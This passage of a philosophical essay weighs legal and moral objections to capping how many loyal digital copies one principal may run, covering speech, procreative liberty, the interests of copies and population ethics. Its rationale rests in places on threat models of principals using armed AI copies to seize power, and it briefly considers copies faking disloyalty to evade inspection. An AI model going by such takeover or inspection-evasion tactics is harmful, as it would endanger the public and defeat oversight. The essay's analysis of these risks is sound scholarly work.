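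If the copies could disagree with their principal and leave, they would have a much better claim to freedom of association. They would also be much less dangerous, since she could no longer count on them to obey, and many of them would not be loyal copies. The case for a cap is therefore weakest for the copies with the best claim to associate. A cap of 100 copies per principal would also still let 100 principals who shared a cause bring together 10,000 copies.

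### Private armies

American law has never treated an armed force as an ordinary association. In December 1879, Herman Presser rode through Chicago at the head of about 400 men with rifles, all from a German workers' society that trained its members to use weapons. A court fined him $10 under a new Illinois law that made it a crime for any group of men, other than the official militia and federal troops, to form a military company or parade with arms without the governor's permission.

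The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886). It held that people have no right to form private military companies or to drill and parade with weapons unless the law allows it, and that a state must be able to disperse such groups to keep the peace. It did not require proof that Presser's men had hurt anyone or planned to. The Court also said that the right to bear arms restricted only the federal government, a view it has since abandoned. But in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), which recognised an individual right to own a gun, the Court still read *Presser* as allowing states to ban private paramilitary organisations.

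If a state may forbid 400 armed volunteers, it may presumably forbid a principal to keep 400 armed copies, and it would not have to allow her a smaller number. *Presser* therefore strongly supports restricting armed copies but gives no reason to cap the number of unarmed ones. Presser's men were also free to go home, while loyal copies would never want to, so anyone who thinks Illinois was right to worry about his men should worry more about armed copies.

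### How a cap of 100 would fare in an American court

A cap does not mention speech, so an American court would probably treat any effect on speech as incidental and apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. He argued that burning the card was speech, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction anyway. Under *O'Brien*, a law that incidentally burdens speech is valid if it meets four conditions:

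- The government has the power to pass it.
- It furthers an important or substantial interest.
- That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- It restricts speech no more than is essential to that interest.

A court would apply this test only if the cap burdened the principal's expression. If her copies check invoices, the cap would not burden her expression, and a court would uphold it as applied to those copies if the legislature had any rational reason for it. Suppose instead that she uses her 10,000 copies to publish a newspaper.

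She would probably lose if she argued that the government lacks the power to impose a cap. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which includes the market for chips, software and the services that copies provide. States have a general power to protect public safety.

Preventing an armed takeover is an important interest, but the government must also show that the cap furthers it. Martin stressed in *Junger* that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will relieve them in a direct and material way. The legislature need not wait for a coup, because courts often defer to reasonable predictions about national security, but the government would still have to explain how stopping 9,900 newspaper copies makes a coup less likely. The principal's lawyers would point out that she could run the remaining hundred faster or spread the other 9,900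 among proxies. The government would almost certainly meet this requirement if the copies were armed, but it might well fail to do so for newspaper copies.

Whether the interest is unrelated to expression depends on why the legislature passed the cap. Preventing violence has nothing to do with what the copies publish. But if the legislature's reason is that 10,000 copies would drown out everyone else, it has adopted the aim the Court rejected in *Buckley*, and a much stricter test would apply. Davidson and colleagues list propaganda as one way a leader might take power, so a legislature relying on their work would have to choose carefully which parts to cite. A few incautious speeches by legislators would probably not invalidate the cap, since the Court in *O'Brien* held that legislators' alleged motives were not grounds for striking down an otherwise valid law.

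The legislature should also avoid capping only the copies that publish. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink, partly because it exempted the first $100,000 worth that a publisher used each year and so fell on only a few large newspapers. A cap on publishing copies alone would have the same defect.

The cap is most likely to fail the last condition, that it restricts speech no more than is essential. The Court has relaxed this requirement since 1968, and the government now only has to avoid burdening substantially more speech than its purpose requires, even if a milder rule is available. But in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances to abortion clinics, because the state had not seriously tried less intrusive ways of preventing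 obstruction. A legislature that stopped 99% of a newspaper's copies before it had tried restricting armed copies would be open to the same criticism.

A cap on armed copies would therefore probably survive *O'Brien*, if a court applied that test at all. A cap of 100 on all copies would probably fail if a publisher or campaigner challenged it, but it might stay in force against everyone else. Montana's right-to-compute law would make a state cap there even harder to defend.

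### The moral claim

A court's ruling would not settle whether a cap wrongs the principal. The US Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights disagree about whether a state may limit the speech of people with greater reach to protect those with less, and a principal's moral claim can hardly depend on where her computers are. Legislators who think the Supreme Court was wrong in *Buckley* could consistently believe that a cap is unconstitutional but fair to the principal.

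Mill argued in *On Liberty* that free speech is valuable partly because people correct their mistakes by hearing opinions they do not share. If the state silenced the principal, the public might lose an argument that nobody else would make, whereas if it limited her to 100 copies, the public would still hear the argument, but less often. Voters she could not reach in time would still lose something, but repeating an argument does not make it any better. Repetition can also do harm, because people have limited time to listen and may assume that an opinion they hear often is one that many people hold.

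Mill also thought that the same words could deserve protection in one setting and not in another. A newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. He assumed that newspaper readers would have time to think before they acted. The public can likewise think about what a principal says and disagree, but when she speaks to her own copies, she is giving orders they have no wish to refuse. Freedom of speech therefore gives her little reason to object to a cap on how many copies she may command, though it does give her a reason to object to limits on how she may talk to the public.

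Copies that are persons might have a moral claim to speak even where the law denies it. That claim would matter most when a copy wanted to say something its principal did not want it to say. But a copy willing to say it anyway might no longer be loyal, and the cap would not count disloyal copies. An inspector would then have to distinguish a copy that had stopped being loyal from one that was faking disloyalty so that its principal could run another copy.

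## Reproductive freedom and the interests of existing copies

Suppose the contract lawyer in Hanson's story, now an emulation, wants to copy herself. She can object that a cap interferes with more than her property and speech. Her neighbours are free to have as many children as they like, and copying is the closest she can come to having a child. It may be her only way to reproduce, because Hanson expected that early emulation technology could neither create a baby's brain from scratch nor model how a child's brain develops.

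In the worked case, this appeal to parents' freedom could help only those private principals who run copies of their own minds.

### What procreative liberty protects

The American legal scholar John Robertson defended this freedom in *Children of Choice* (1994). He argued that control over whether to have children is so central to a person's identity and dignity that the state should presume in favour of people's own choices. Anyone who wants to restrict those choices has to show that the choices would do serious harm. The right is negative. The state must not interfere, but it need not provide the means, so it would not have to give the lawyer a computer.

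Robertson (2000), in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited*, applied the argument to human cloning, assuming scientists had made it safe. Some couples have no healthy eggs or sperm, or carry genes for a severe disease such as cystic fibrosis. Cloning might be their only acceptable way to have a biologically related child, and he thought the law should protect it like any other fertility treatment. Other couples could conceive without cloning but would prefer a clone. They are claiming a right to choose their child's entire genome, and Robertson thought it was too early to say whether anyone has that right. He added that society might want to limit the number of clones, but he thought this concern arose only with these fertile couples.

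The lawyer resembles the infertile couples because she may have no other way to reproduce. But Robertson defended those couples partly by saying that they want a related child, not a duplicate of one parent. He also doubted that parents could make a cloned child exactly like its source, even if they tried. His reassurance doesn't cover the lawyer's wish for a duplicate or, if she wants a loyal one, her wish to settle in advance what it will care about most.

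Havstad, who also writes about human cloning, argues that people who value liberty enough to defend a right to clone cannot dismiss the clone's own claim to self-determination. Likewise, if the lawyer's control over her own life matters enough to rule out a cap, she has to explain why her copy should have so little control over its life.

Robertson's argument also sets no obvious limit on how many children or copies someone may have. Humanum Review objects that he values control over reproduction more than reproduction itself. If control matters most, someone exercises as much of it in deciding to have a fourth child as in deciding to have a first, and the same would be true of a fourth copy or a ten-thousandth.

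### From the first copy to the ten-thousandth

In *One Child*, the philosopher Conly (2016) argues that the right to have children covers only a limited number. One of the two possible grounds she considers for this right is that people have a right to whatever they need for a decent life. That would give them a right to food, but not to lobster and champagne. Conly doubts that people need children to live well. Even if some do, she says, one child is enough, because a family with one child is just as much a family as a larger one.

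According to Hedberg's review of Conly's book on the subject, Conly divides the interest in having children into three parts: having biological offspring, having a family, and being treated as no less worthy than others to have one. A first copy might give the lawyer something similar, since it would carry on her memories and character and keep her company. If she wants copies so that she can survive an accident, a saved state would be enough, and a cap on running copies would not count it.

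A family interest in the ten-thousandth copy is much harder to find. If the lawyer never slept and divided every hour of the year equally among 10,000 copies, each would get about 53 minutes of her time. She might still benefit from their work, but she would do so as an employer rather than as a relative.

Parents of large families might reply that they love their fifth child as much as their first and don't think of the child as a luxury, and this is surely true. But their love is a reason to value a child who exists, and it doesn't show that they could not have lived decently with four.

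The interest in equal treatment is harder to reconcile with a general limit on copying. Hedberg objects that a global one-child rule would mostly affect African countries, which have the highest fertility rates, and might suggest that their people need more control than others. A limit on all copying would similarly restrict emulated people, while their biological neighbours could have ten children each. A cap on loyal copies is less open to this objection, because it would also bind biological principals and would let the lawyer make as many independent copies as she liked.

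The other ground Conly considers is autonomy, or people's right to shape their lives by their own values. She thinks the extent of this right depends on how much harm exercising it would do. People may practise their religion, for example, but not if it requires human sacrifice. She argues that having more than one child is now too harmful to be a right, citing a United Nations projection of 11.2 billion people by 2100. (The UN has since lowered that projection by about a billion.) *Beyond the one-child policy*, a reply to Conly, traces her proposal to her earlier defence of coercive paternalism. But this part of her argument doesn't depend on paternalism, since it is about harm to other people.

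For copies, the autonomy argument therefore depends on the harm-prevention case. If the lawyer's 10,000 copies only draft contracts, Conly's reasoning gives no grounds for stopping them until someone shows that their numbers are dangerous. But by the same reasoning, the lawyer can't defeat a cap just by comparing herself to a parent, because a cap of 100 would already allow her far more copies than any interest in having a family requires.

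### Hanson's case for letting emulations multiply

Hanson thinks an emulation might plausibly agree to be copied if she decided that the copy would find its life "worth living", meaning that it would rather have existed than not. She can judge this better than a parent can for a child, because the copy will start with her memories and values. She also has a reason to be careful, since whoever wakes up with no job and a large debt will remember agreeing to it.

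Her judgement is less reliable if someone alters the copy to make it loyal, because she is then predicting the reactions of a mind that no longer shares her values. Competition could also distort the test. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values", because such people are the most likely to repay their loans. Before long, most emulations would be copies of the few people willing to work for the lowest wages, who value life even when it is hard or short. These copies might all sincerely say their lives were worth living, but only because investors had passed over anyone who would have said otherwise.

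Hanson nevertheless thinks that allowing emulations to multiply could make almost everyone better off. Wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, and ordinary people who owned shares in firms that lend to emulations could gain more than they lost. Emulations who copied themselves many times would be poorer per copy, but Hanson compares them to parents who would rather pay for children than live in leisure.

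The tax he prefers to a ban would pay people who would otherwise lose out. He admits that the losers would be hard to identify, and that political systems often fail to make deals that would benefit everyone. He also notes that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

He thinks delay would make matters worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper while governments held emulation back, so the eventual change would be more sudden. The first few emulations would also have a greater advantage over latecomers, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. Without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would go ahead anyway.

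Hanson advises integrating emulations into society to keep the peace. He says short people don't revolt against tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall, whereas sharply segregated classes have often rebelled. He would therefore let emulations live, work, lend and trade alongside everyone else. He warns that especially heavy taxes on emulations, or laws that treat them as property, might be particularly unwise.

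These arguments support accepting emulations who work for themselves. A fully loyal copy would give its earnings to its principal and put her aims ahead of any friendships with the neighbours. Hanson himself compares having loyal human-level AI systems to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner. A cap on loyal copies might even encourage the multiplication he defends, because a principal who had reached her limit could hire independent emulations instead.

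### Welfare, public money and votes

Bostrom and Shulman are more willing to regulate. They hold that reproductive freedom would need adapting for AI systems with superhuman reproductive abilities. More generally, they think the ease of copying may justify different rules for digital minds than for otherwise equivalent biological ones. They give three main reasons.

One concern is the welfare of the new minds. Parents usually care about their children, but a company or state that makes minds for its own purposes may not. Bostrom and Shulman want rules against creating minds whose lives would not be adequately good, whether because of their treatment or their design. They add that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. Hanson's test relies on that approval, so the two approaches could conflict over a copy that suffers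 but was selected for its willingness to tolerate suffering.

Another reason is that copying would strain a social safety net much sooner than human births would. If every digital person received a basic income of $1,000 a month, one principal's 10,000 copies would receive $120 million a year.

The remaining reason is voting, since a principal could mass-produce supporters for any cause.

None of these is a good reason for a cap on loyal copies in particular. A welfare rule would forbid even one miserable copy and permit 10,000 that live well. Independent copies who lose their jobs strain the safety net more than loyal ones do, because the law could require a principal to support her loyal copies. And if copies can vote, a principal with 100 of them has 100 extra votes even under a cap. Making her share one vote with all her copies would be more effective.

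Bostrom and Shulman also worry that, without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest would override the values of existing governments and voters. This favours a limit on numbers, but the limit would have to cover independent minds too. Their reasons therefore weaken the lawyer's claim to unlimited copying more than they support a cap on loyal copies alone. Society can allow parents their freedom partly because human children arrive slowly, whereas the lawyer's copies would arrive quickly.

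### Copies that are already running

As in the worked case, 250,000 loyal copies may already be running when the legislature acts. It could pass a cap on new copies, forbidding any principal who already has 100 or more from starting another but letting existing copies continue. Or it could pass a retroactive cap, requiring every principal with more than 100 copies to reduce the number to 100.

A cap on new copies need not threaten existing copies, and it might even protect them, because a principal who could not replace her copies would have a reason to look after them. But she could load a new mind onto the computer that runs an old one, or restore a copy to last year's saved state, and say that the total had not changed. The overwritten copy would lose everything, and the restored copy would lose a year of its life. To prevent this, the law would have to count the replacement or the restored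 copy as a new one.

Such a cap also has drawbacks for everyone else. The twenty private principals could keep 10,000 copies each for as long as those copies lasted, while a newcomer could have only 100. A legislature that feared an armed takeover would probably not want to wait for the existing copies to wear out.

Under a retroactive cap, each private principal has to stop 9,900 copies, and how this affects the copies' interests depends on what happens to them. She could delete them, pause them, store their saved states, or release them from their loyalty.

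Deletion is the most serious way a cap could harm existing copies, though people may disagree about how much a copy loses if thousands like it survive. Hanson imagines emulations who see deletion as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, since "they" would lose only what had happened since the last copying. He expects this attitude to spread, because emulations who held it could take more profitable risks. The philosopher Kamm gives a reason to resist it in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, arguing that people would deserve the same respect even if they all had the same genes and traits, because each is "not replaceable to himself".

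Kamm is discussing clones, who, unlike digital copies, do not share memories. A copy that started an hour ago has little that its siblings lack, but one that has run for ten years may have its own friends and unfinished work. Still, if each is a separate subject, her point applies to both, because a sibling with the same memories does not give a deleted copy any more life.

Pausing a copy is much less serious if someone later restarts it. Bostrom and Shulman compare an emulated human's survival to regaining consciousness after a coma, and a long pause could be similar. The copy's skills would still be out of date, and its friends would be older or gone.

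A principal could shorten these absences by running her copies in rotation. If the cap let 100 of her 10,000 copies run at once, each would run for about three and a half days a year. If she used the spare hardware to run them a hundred times faster, each would experience a full year in that time. The copies would then lose little life, though they would lose most of their contact with slower people. The cap would also do little to reduce her power.

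Storing a copy differs from pausing it mainly in that the principal can use the hardware for something else. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer that the full state of an advanced AI system be saved whenever someone ends a running instance. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the system's running costs on this may be reasonable. For a principal who spends $10 million a year running her copies, that would be $10,000 a year. The greater danger is that nobody ever restarts the stored copies, which cannot complain. A legislature could reduce this danger by giving the files to an independent trustee and setting a date for reviewing whether the copies could safely run again.

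Release is attractive because the cap counts only loyal copies, so a released copy could keep running. But someone would also have to change the copy's motives, because a copy with a legal right to leave might still put its principal's aims first. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. But a loyal copy's earlier state would probably decide as its principal wished. And if loyalty is central to who the copy is, changing it may amount to replacing the copy with someone else.

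Releasing many copies would also create the problems that Bostrom and Shulman describe. In the worked case, up to 247,900 newly independent minds would need hardware and a livelihood. Copies of a contract lawyer could perhaps support themselves, but a designed AI that can only check invoices might struggle.

It may be unclear whether the copies have interests at all. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, recommend not creating AI systems if it is unclear whether they would deserve the same moral consideration as humans. Treating such systems as persons might lead us to let five people die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, while treating them as things might lead us to enslave or kill beings who matter as much as we do. This advice comes too late for copies already running, but similar caution favours storing them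 over deleting them, because a mistaken deletion can't be undone.

The copies' interests are therefore a strong objection to a retroactive cap that allows deletion, and a weaker one to a cap that requires storage and a real prospect of revival. They are no objection to a cap on new copies that also prevents overwriting.

### Whether a copy may copy itself

If the lawyer has a right to make copies and her copies are persons, they presumably have the same right. Bostrom and Shulman's principle that moral status does not depend on how a being came into existence gives this view some support.

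The difficulty is that each copy would also have the right to make copies. Suppose each mind may make only one copy in its lifetime, and copying takes a minute. The lawyer makes one copy, that copy makes another, and so on, until there are 10,000 of her in just under a week. If each mind may make two, there are more than 10,000 after 13 minutes. Conly's limit works for human families because two parents share one child, children take decades to grow up, and parents eventually die.

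A workable right would have to belong to the whole family of copies. Hanson expects some families to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member can make more on its own, though their aim would be to keep their prices up. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that closely related instances might share rights and responsibilities. The lawyer could accept a shared allowance before she made her first copy, and every copy would remember accepting it.

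A loyal copy's duplicates would normally serve the same principal. If the copy's right to reproduce could override the cap, the principal could exceed her limit by telling a single copy to duplicate itself. The law could prevent this by counting every loyal duplicate against her limit, whichever copy made it.

She might also break the law and start thousands of extra copies, which would have interests of their own. Bostrom and Shulman say measures might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if similar minds created lawfully kept theirs. This would reduce the incentive to make such copies without destroying any of them for their maker's offence.

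### Whether built-in loyalty discredits a copy's wishes

Suppose an inspector tells two loyal copies that a retroactive cap may end their lives. One begs to be spared, and the other says it will happily accept deletion if that saves its principal money. The inspector may be unsure whether to believe either, since the developers chose what both copies care about.

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen defends building robots that want to serve people. A common objection is that if this were acceptable, engineering humans to be eager to serve would be too. He replies that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the available explanations do not apply to robots. He defends the idea again in *Designing People to Serve*. According to IEET's summary of his thesis, robots could be both persons and dedicated servants without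 being wronged by their design.

Chomanski points out that designing a mind, unlike manipulating one, does not override existing judgement and values, because a mind that nobody has built yet has none. A professor who slips a mind-control pill into a student's water to make her choose his field does override hers. On this view, a loyal copy's wishes are as much its own as anybody's, since humans did not choose their basic desires either.

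But Chomanski argues in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) that building such servants is unethical because it shows a manipulative attitude in the people who do it. Bales argues that designing willing servants with moral status violates their autonomy.

Schwitzgebel and Garza object to the servants' character. They want any AI that deserves the same consideration as a human to have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might impose. The designs they object to include a cow engineered to consent to being eaten and a conscious space probe that wants above all to sacrifice itself while gathering data about the sun. They warn that such servants' cheerfulness would tempt us to think nothing was wrong, especially when we stood to benefit.

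By this standard, no one should make a fully loyal copy with humanlike moral status, so the cap on such copies should be zero rather than 100. But this objection to making such copies is not a reason to delete existing ones. A person whose parents taught her to think little of herself has as much right to live as anyone else.

Bostrom and Shulman take a position between these views. They say that giving AI systems specific motivations is not generally wrong, but they distrust engineered consent, so they would protect a copy's welfare as well as ask what it agrees to.

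A forum essay, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, argues that ideas like consent fit badly when the makers of a mind decide what it will want. In its example, a political campaign trains AI systems to post propaganda. After the candidate loses, the systems keep posting, and the public wants them removed. Losing a social media account is an annoyance for a human, but it might feel like being unable to breathe for a mind shaped by a billion rounds of training to produce political advertisements.

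The example suggests separating two reasons to listen to a wish. A wish can be evidence of what is good for the one who has it, and frustrating it can also hurt. Loyalty weakens the evidence, because the copy that begs to live may be trying to preserve its principal's workforce, and the one that accepts deletion may be trying to save her money. An inspector would learn more by finding out whether the copies enjoy their lives and have projects of their own. But frustrating a loyal copy's wish can still hurt it. If a copy enjoys its life, deletion takes something from it, whatever it says and whoever designed its wishes. Because deletion is irreversible, the inspector should be slower to accept a copy's offer to die than its request to live.

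If an engineered wish to multiply could override a cap, developers would put that wish into every copy. Bostrom and Shulman say we should prefer to create minds whose preferences do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population. This is a reason to forbid building copies that suffer when they cannot reproduce. Copies that already suffer this way might deserve help, perhaps through a change to their motives that an earlier saved state could veto. But letting them multiply would not solve the problem, because every new copy would have the same wish.

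## Whether copies that are never made count against a cap

A legislature could avoid harming existing copies by passing its cap before any are running. Suppose the twenty private principals and the state agency have bought hardware for 250,000 copies but have not started them. A cap of 100 each would stop 247,900 of those copies from ever running. If all of them would have enjoyed their lives, an opponent can object that the cap prevents 247,900 good lives.

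The objection that copies never made count against a cap does not apply to tools. It assumes that the absence of a good life is bad in some way. Philosophers disagree about this assumption in population ethics, which studies choices that affect the existence, number and identity of new people (Heyd 2009). Most of the debate is about human beings, so anyone who uses it to argue for or against a cap is extending it to digital copies.

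### Whether anyone misses out

Utilitarians hold that we should bring about as much happiness as we can, which seems to imply that couples should have as many happy children as possible. In 1967, Narveson denied that it does. Broome (2005) quotes him as saying, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Narveson argued that being born can't make a baby happier than it was before, because it didn't exist.

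On this reasoning, nobody misses out when a principal obeys the cap and leaves a computer idle. Kamm's point that each person is irreplaceable to herself is a reason to protect a copy that is already running, but it doesn't apply to a copy that is never started, because that copy never exists as a person.

In *Genethics*, David Heyd defends a "radically person-affecting" thesis. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. A legislature that accepted a strict version would consider how the copies might affect other people, such as the principals who would profit from them and the neighbours they might endanger. It would give no weight to the good lives the copies would have had.

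The strict version is hard to accept. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, imagine a choice between two futures, one where everyone has an excellent life and one where everyone has a hellish life. The futures contain different people, and the choice doesn't affect anyone alive now. If existence can't be better or worse for a person than non-existence, neither future is better for anybody, so a strict person-affecting view can't rank the first above the second. The same would be true if a developer could fill the 247,900 places with either blissful or tormented minds. Shulman and Bostrom add that a strict view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, and they expect most people to reject it for that reason.

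It is also hard to say who "will exist" when that depends on the decision being made. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes someone who ignores a merely possible person's interests and decides to create her. The decision makes her a future person, whose interests count. If her life would be bad, he should now change his mind, but then she becomes merely possible again, and he may return to his first decision. Legislators thinking about miserable copies could keep reversing themselves in the same way. They could avoid this by counting only minds that will exist whatever they decide, which here would include at most the 2,100 copies that the cap allows.

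### Whether existing can be better for a copy

Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, distinguishes two kinds of benefit. A person receives an absolute benefit if she is in a state that is good for her, and a comparative benefit if she is in a state that is better for her than some alternative. A dying cancer patient whose treatment eases her pain receives only a comparative benefit, because her condition is still bad.

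Bykvist thinks that creating someone with a happy life gives them an absolute benefit, even though they did not exist beforehand. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined leaving broken glass in the woods, where it later wounds a child. Parfit would have harmed the child even if the child did not exist when he left the glass.

However, Bykvist denies that existence is a comparative benefit. Applied to a copy, his argument runs as follows:

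1. Suppose that existing is better for the copy than never existing.
2. Then never existing is worse for the copy than existing.
3. If this is a real loss, never existing would be worse for the copy even if it never existed.
4. But if it never existed, there would be no copy for anything to be worse for.

He concludes that the first claim is false. The philosopher Nils Holtug tried to defend the comparison by giving non-existence a value of zero, since nothing good or bad happens to someone who never exists. Broome answered that lacking a temperature doesn't make logic zero degrees, and so colder than the ocean. Bykvist agrees, and adds that there is no person for whom non-existence could be neutral.

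Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the third step. They think one state can be better for a person than another as long as the person exists. On this view, existing can be better for a running copy that enjoys its life than never having existed. It doesn't follow that it would have been worse for the copy if nobody had started it. To decide what is better for someone, they suggest asking what a guardian angel who cared only about that person would prefer. The angel would choose a good life over no life, and no life over a terrible one.

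Bykvist accepts that an angel might prefer, for a miserable person's sake, that the person had never been born. He compares non-existence to a vaccine, which is good because of what it prevents. But he doesn't count non-existence as a benefit, because nobody can enjoy being saved from a bad life by never existing.

Neither side holds that an unmade copy has a complaint against the cap. It could have one only if merely possible beings lose out by never existing, as the philosopher Ingmar Persson believes they do. The paper *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* replies that his argument is invalid and has false premises, and that we can make sense of our duties about procreation without it.

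The dispute affects how a legislature should compare the two outcomes. In Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's version of the person-affecting idea, one outcome can be better than another if it is better for someone who exists in either of them. They also hold that existing can be better for someone than never existing, so a world with 247,900 extra happy copies can be better than a world without them because it is better for those copies.

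Bykvist points out a difficulty with deciding what is right by comparing being created with never existing. If the legislature rejects the cap, there will be copies for whom the cap would have been worse, so passing it would have been wrong. If it passes the cap, there will be no such copies, so passing it was not wrong. Legislators could not work out whether to vote for the cap without first knowing how they would vote. One way to avoid this is to compare how much good and bad each outcome contains for people, without asking whether anyone is better off for having been created.

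### Adding up the well-being

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, explains that on this view a new child makes the world better, apart from any joy it brings to others, by as much as the child's life is above a neutral life, which is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If copies would have lives as good as a child's, a legislature that accepts the total view has to count the copies a cap prevents in full.

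Most people resist this conclusion. Broome calls the idea that adding a person is ethically neutral "the intuition of neutrality". He says he shares it, but in *Weighing Lives* (2004) he argued that it is very hard to make consistent. Suppose a developer can start a copy whose life will be worth 5 units of well-being, start the same copy with a life worth 6, or leave the computer off. If starting the copy with either life is exactly as good as leaving the computer off, the two lives must be equally good. But the life worth 6 is better, so at most one level of well-being can be neutral in this sense.

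Someone might answer that adding a life is neutral in another sense, because we can't compare the world with that life to the world without it. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality can cancel out real harms. For example, starting 247,900 copies might endanger the neighbours. But if the extra lives make the two outcomes incomparable, starting the copies may not be worse overall, even though the extra lives were supposed to make no ethical difference.

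Another response is to accept that only one level of lifetime well-being is neutral and to set it above zero. *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma* (1997) proposes this view, called critical-level utilitarianism, to answer questions about how many people there should be. In this view, a new life adds value to the world only to the extent that its lifetime well-being exceeds the critical level. A life below that level makes the world worse, even if the person living it is glad to be alive.

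The reason to accept such an odd result is that the total view has one too. Parfit showed that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better on the total view. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Copying makes it a more practical problem, since Hanson expects competition to push copies' wages down to the lowest they will accept. A population of 2,100 copies with lives worth 10 units each has a total of 21,000, while 250,000 copies with lives worth 0.1 each have a total of 25,000, so the larger and much poorer population is better on the total view. With a critical level of 4, the smaller population is worth 12,600 and the larger one −975,000.

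### Happy lives and miserable ones

Many people would say that a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child they know would suffer terribly, but no similar reason to conceive one who would be happy. The philosopher Jeff McMahan named this pair of judgements the Asymmetry, and Frick (2014) defended it at length in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*. If the Asymmetry is correct, preventing miserable copies counts in favour of a cap, but preventing happy ones doesn't count against it.

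The difficulty is explaining why happiness and misery should differ in this way. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that philosophers have gone wrong by treating well-being as something to promote. He thinks our reasons to give people well-being depend on their existing. Promises are similar. We have a reason to keep the promises we make and a reason not to make a promise we know we will break, but no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them.

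In the same way, a principal might have a reason to ensure that, if she starts a copy, its life goes well. She can do this either by starting a happy copy or by starting none, so the reason doesn't favour either choice. If the copy would certainly be miserable, she can do this only by not starting it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones, although they criticise it. The forum essay *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick confuses two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern individuals.

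The analogy with promises is also open to doubt. A kept promise is valuable mainly because someone was owed it, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it. A principal who started a copy with a wonderful life would have given it something good, as Bykvist's account of absolute benefits allows, and it is not obvious why that should never be a reason to start the copy.

In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer thinks every attempt to defend the Asymmetry has failed. He believes our reason to settle planets throughout the galaxy and bring about trillions of happy lives is about as strong as our reason to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Someone who agreed with him would count the 247,900 missing lives as a serious loss.

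### Why a reason to create is not a right to be created

Even if Pummer is correct, the cap does not violate the rights of the copies it prevents, because if a copy is never started, there is nobody to hold those rights. The other objections to a cap appeal to the rights of someone who exists, such as an owner, a speaker, a would-be parent or a running copy. This objection rests only on the claim that the world would be better with more happy minds in it.

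A reason of that kind is easier to outweigh than a right. Most people think it would be wrong to kill one person to create two happy ones, but they don't object when a city refuses planning permission for houses where happy families might have raised children. The city has to weigh the benefits of the houses against their drawbacks, and a legislature could treat the copies a cap prevents in the same way.

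The reason to create happy copies could be weaker still. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer explores a view on which the suffering in a possible life can require us not to create it, while the happiness can make creating it permissible but never required. This explains why people may have children even though every life contains some pain. On this view, a principal could likewise start copies that would suffer a little and enjoy themselves a great deal. But nobody would have to start them, so their happiness gives the legislature no duty to make room for them under the cap.

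A principal might regret relying on the stronger claim that every missing happy life is a loss someone ought to prevent. If that were true, she would do wrong whenever she left a computer idle or used it to forecast the weather. By the same reasoning, the legislature should not only reject a cap but also make her run as many happy copies as her hardware allows, whether she wants them or not. Someone who opposes the cap in the name of liberty can't comfortably accept that.

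### What the cap costs on each view

Suppose each place would hold one copy with a life worth 10 units of well-being. On the total view, leaving 247,900 places empty loses 2,479,000 units. With a critical level of 4, each missing life counts for 6 units, so the loss is 1,487,400. There is no loss on a strict person-affecting view or under the Asymmetry.

The table shows what happens if the lives would be worse. It leaves out effects on everyone except the copies.

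| View | Each life worth 10 | Each life worth 3 | Each life worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | cap loses 2,479,000 | cap loses 743,700 | cap gains 1,239,500 |
| Critical level of 4 | cap loses 1,487,400 | cap gains 247,900 | cap gains 2,231,100 |
| Strict person-affecting view | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Asymmetry | no difference | no difference | cap gains 1,239,500 |

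The results also depend on how long each copy lasts. Hanson expects most copies to exist for one short task. Suppose a place holds ten copies in succession, each with a life worth 1 unit, instead of one copy with a life worth 10. On the total view, both options are worth 10 units. But with a critical level of 4, each short life counts as minus 3, so the ten together make the world worse by 30. Shulman and Bostrom raise the related concern that if death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts off further life, rapid turnover brings more of that harm per year lived.

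A legislature would also have to guess how many copies would be miserable. If one copy in twenty would have a life worth minus 5 and the rest would have lives worth 10, then on the total view the cap still causes a net loss of 2,293,075 units. On the Asymmetry, the cap is an improvement, because preventing the 235,505 good lives is no loss and preventing the 12,395 bad ones is a gain of 61,975 units.

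### If other minds fill the places

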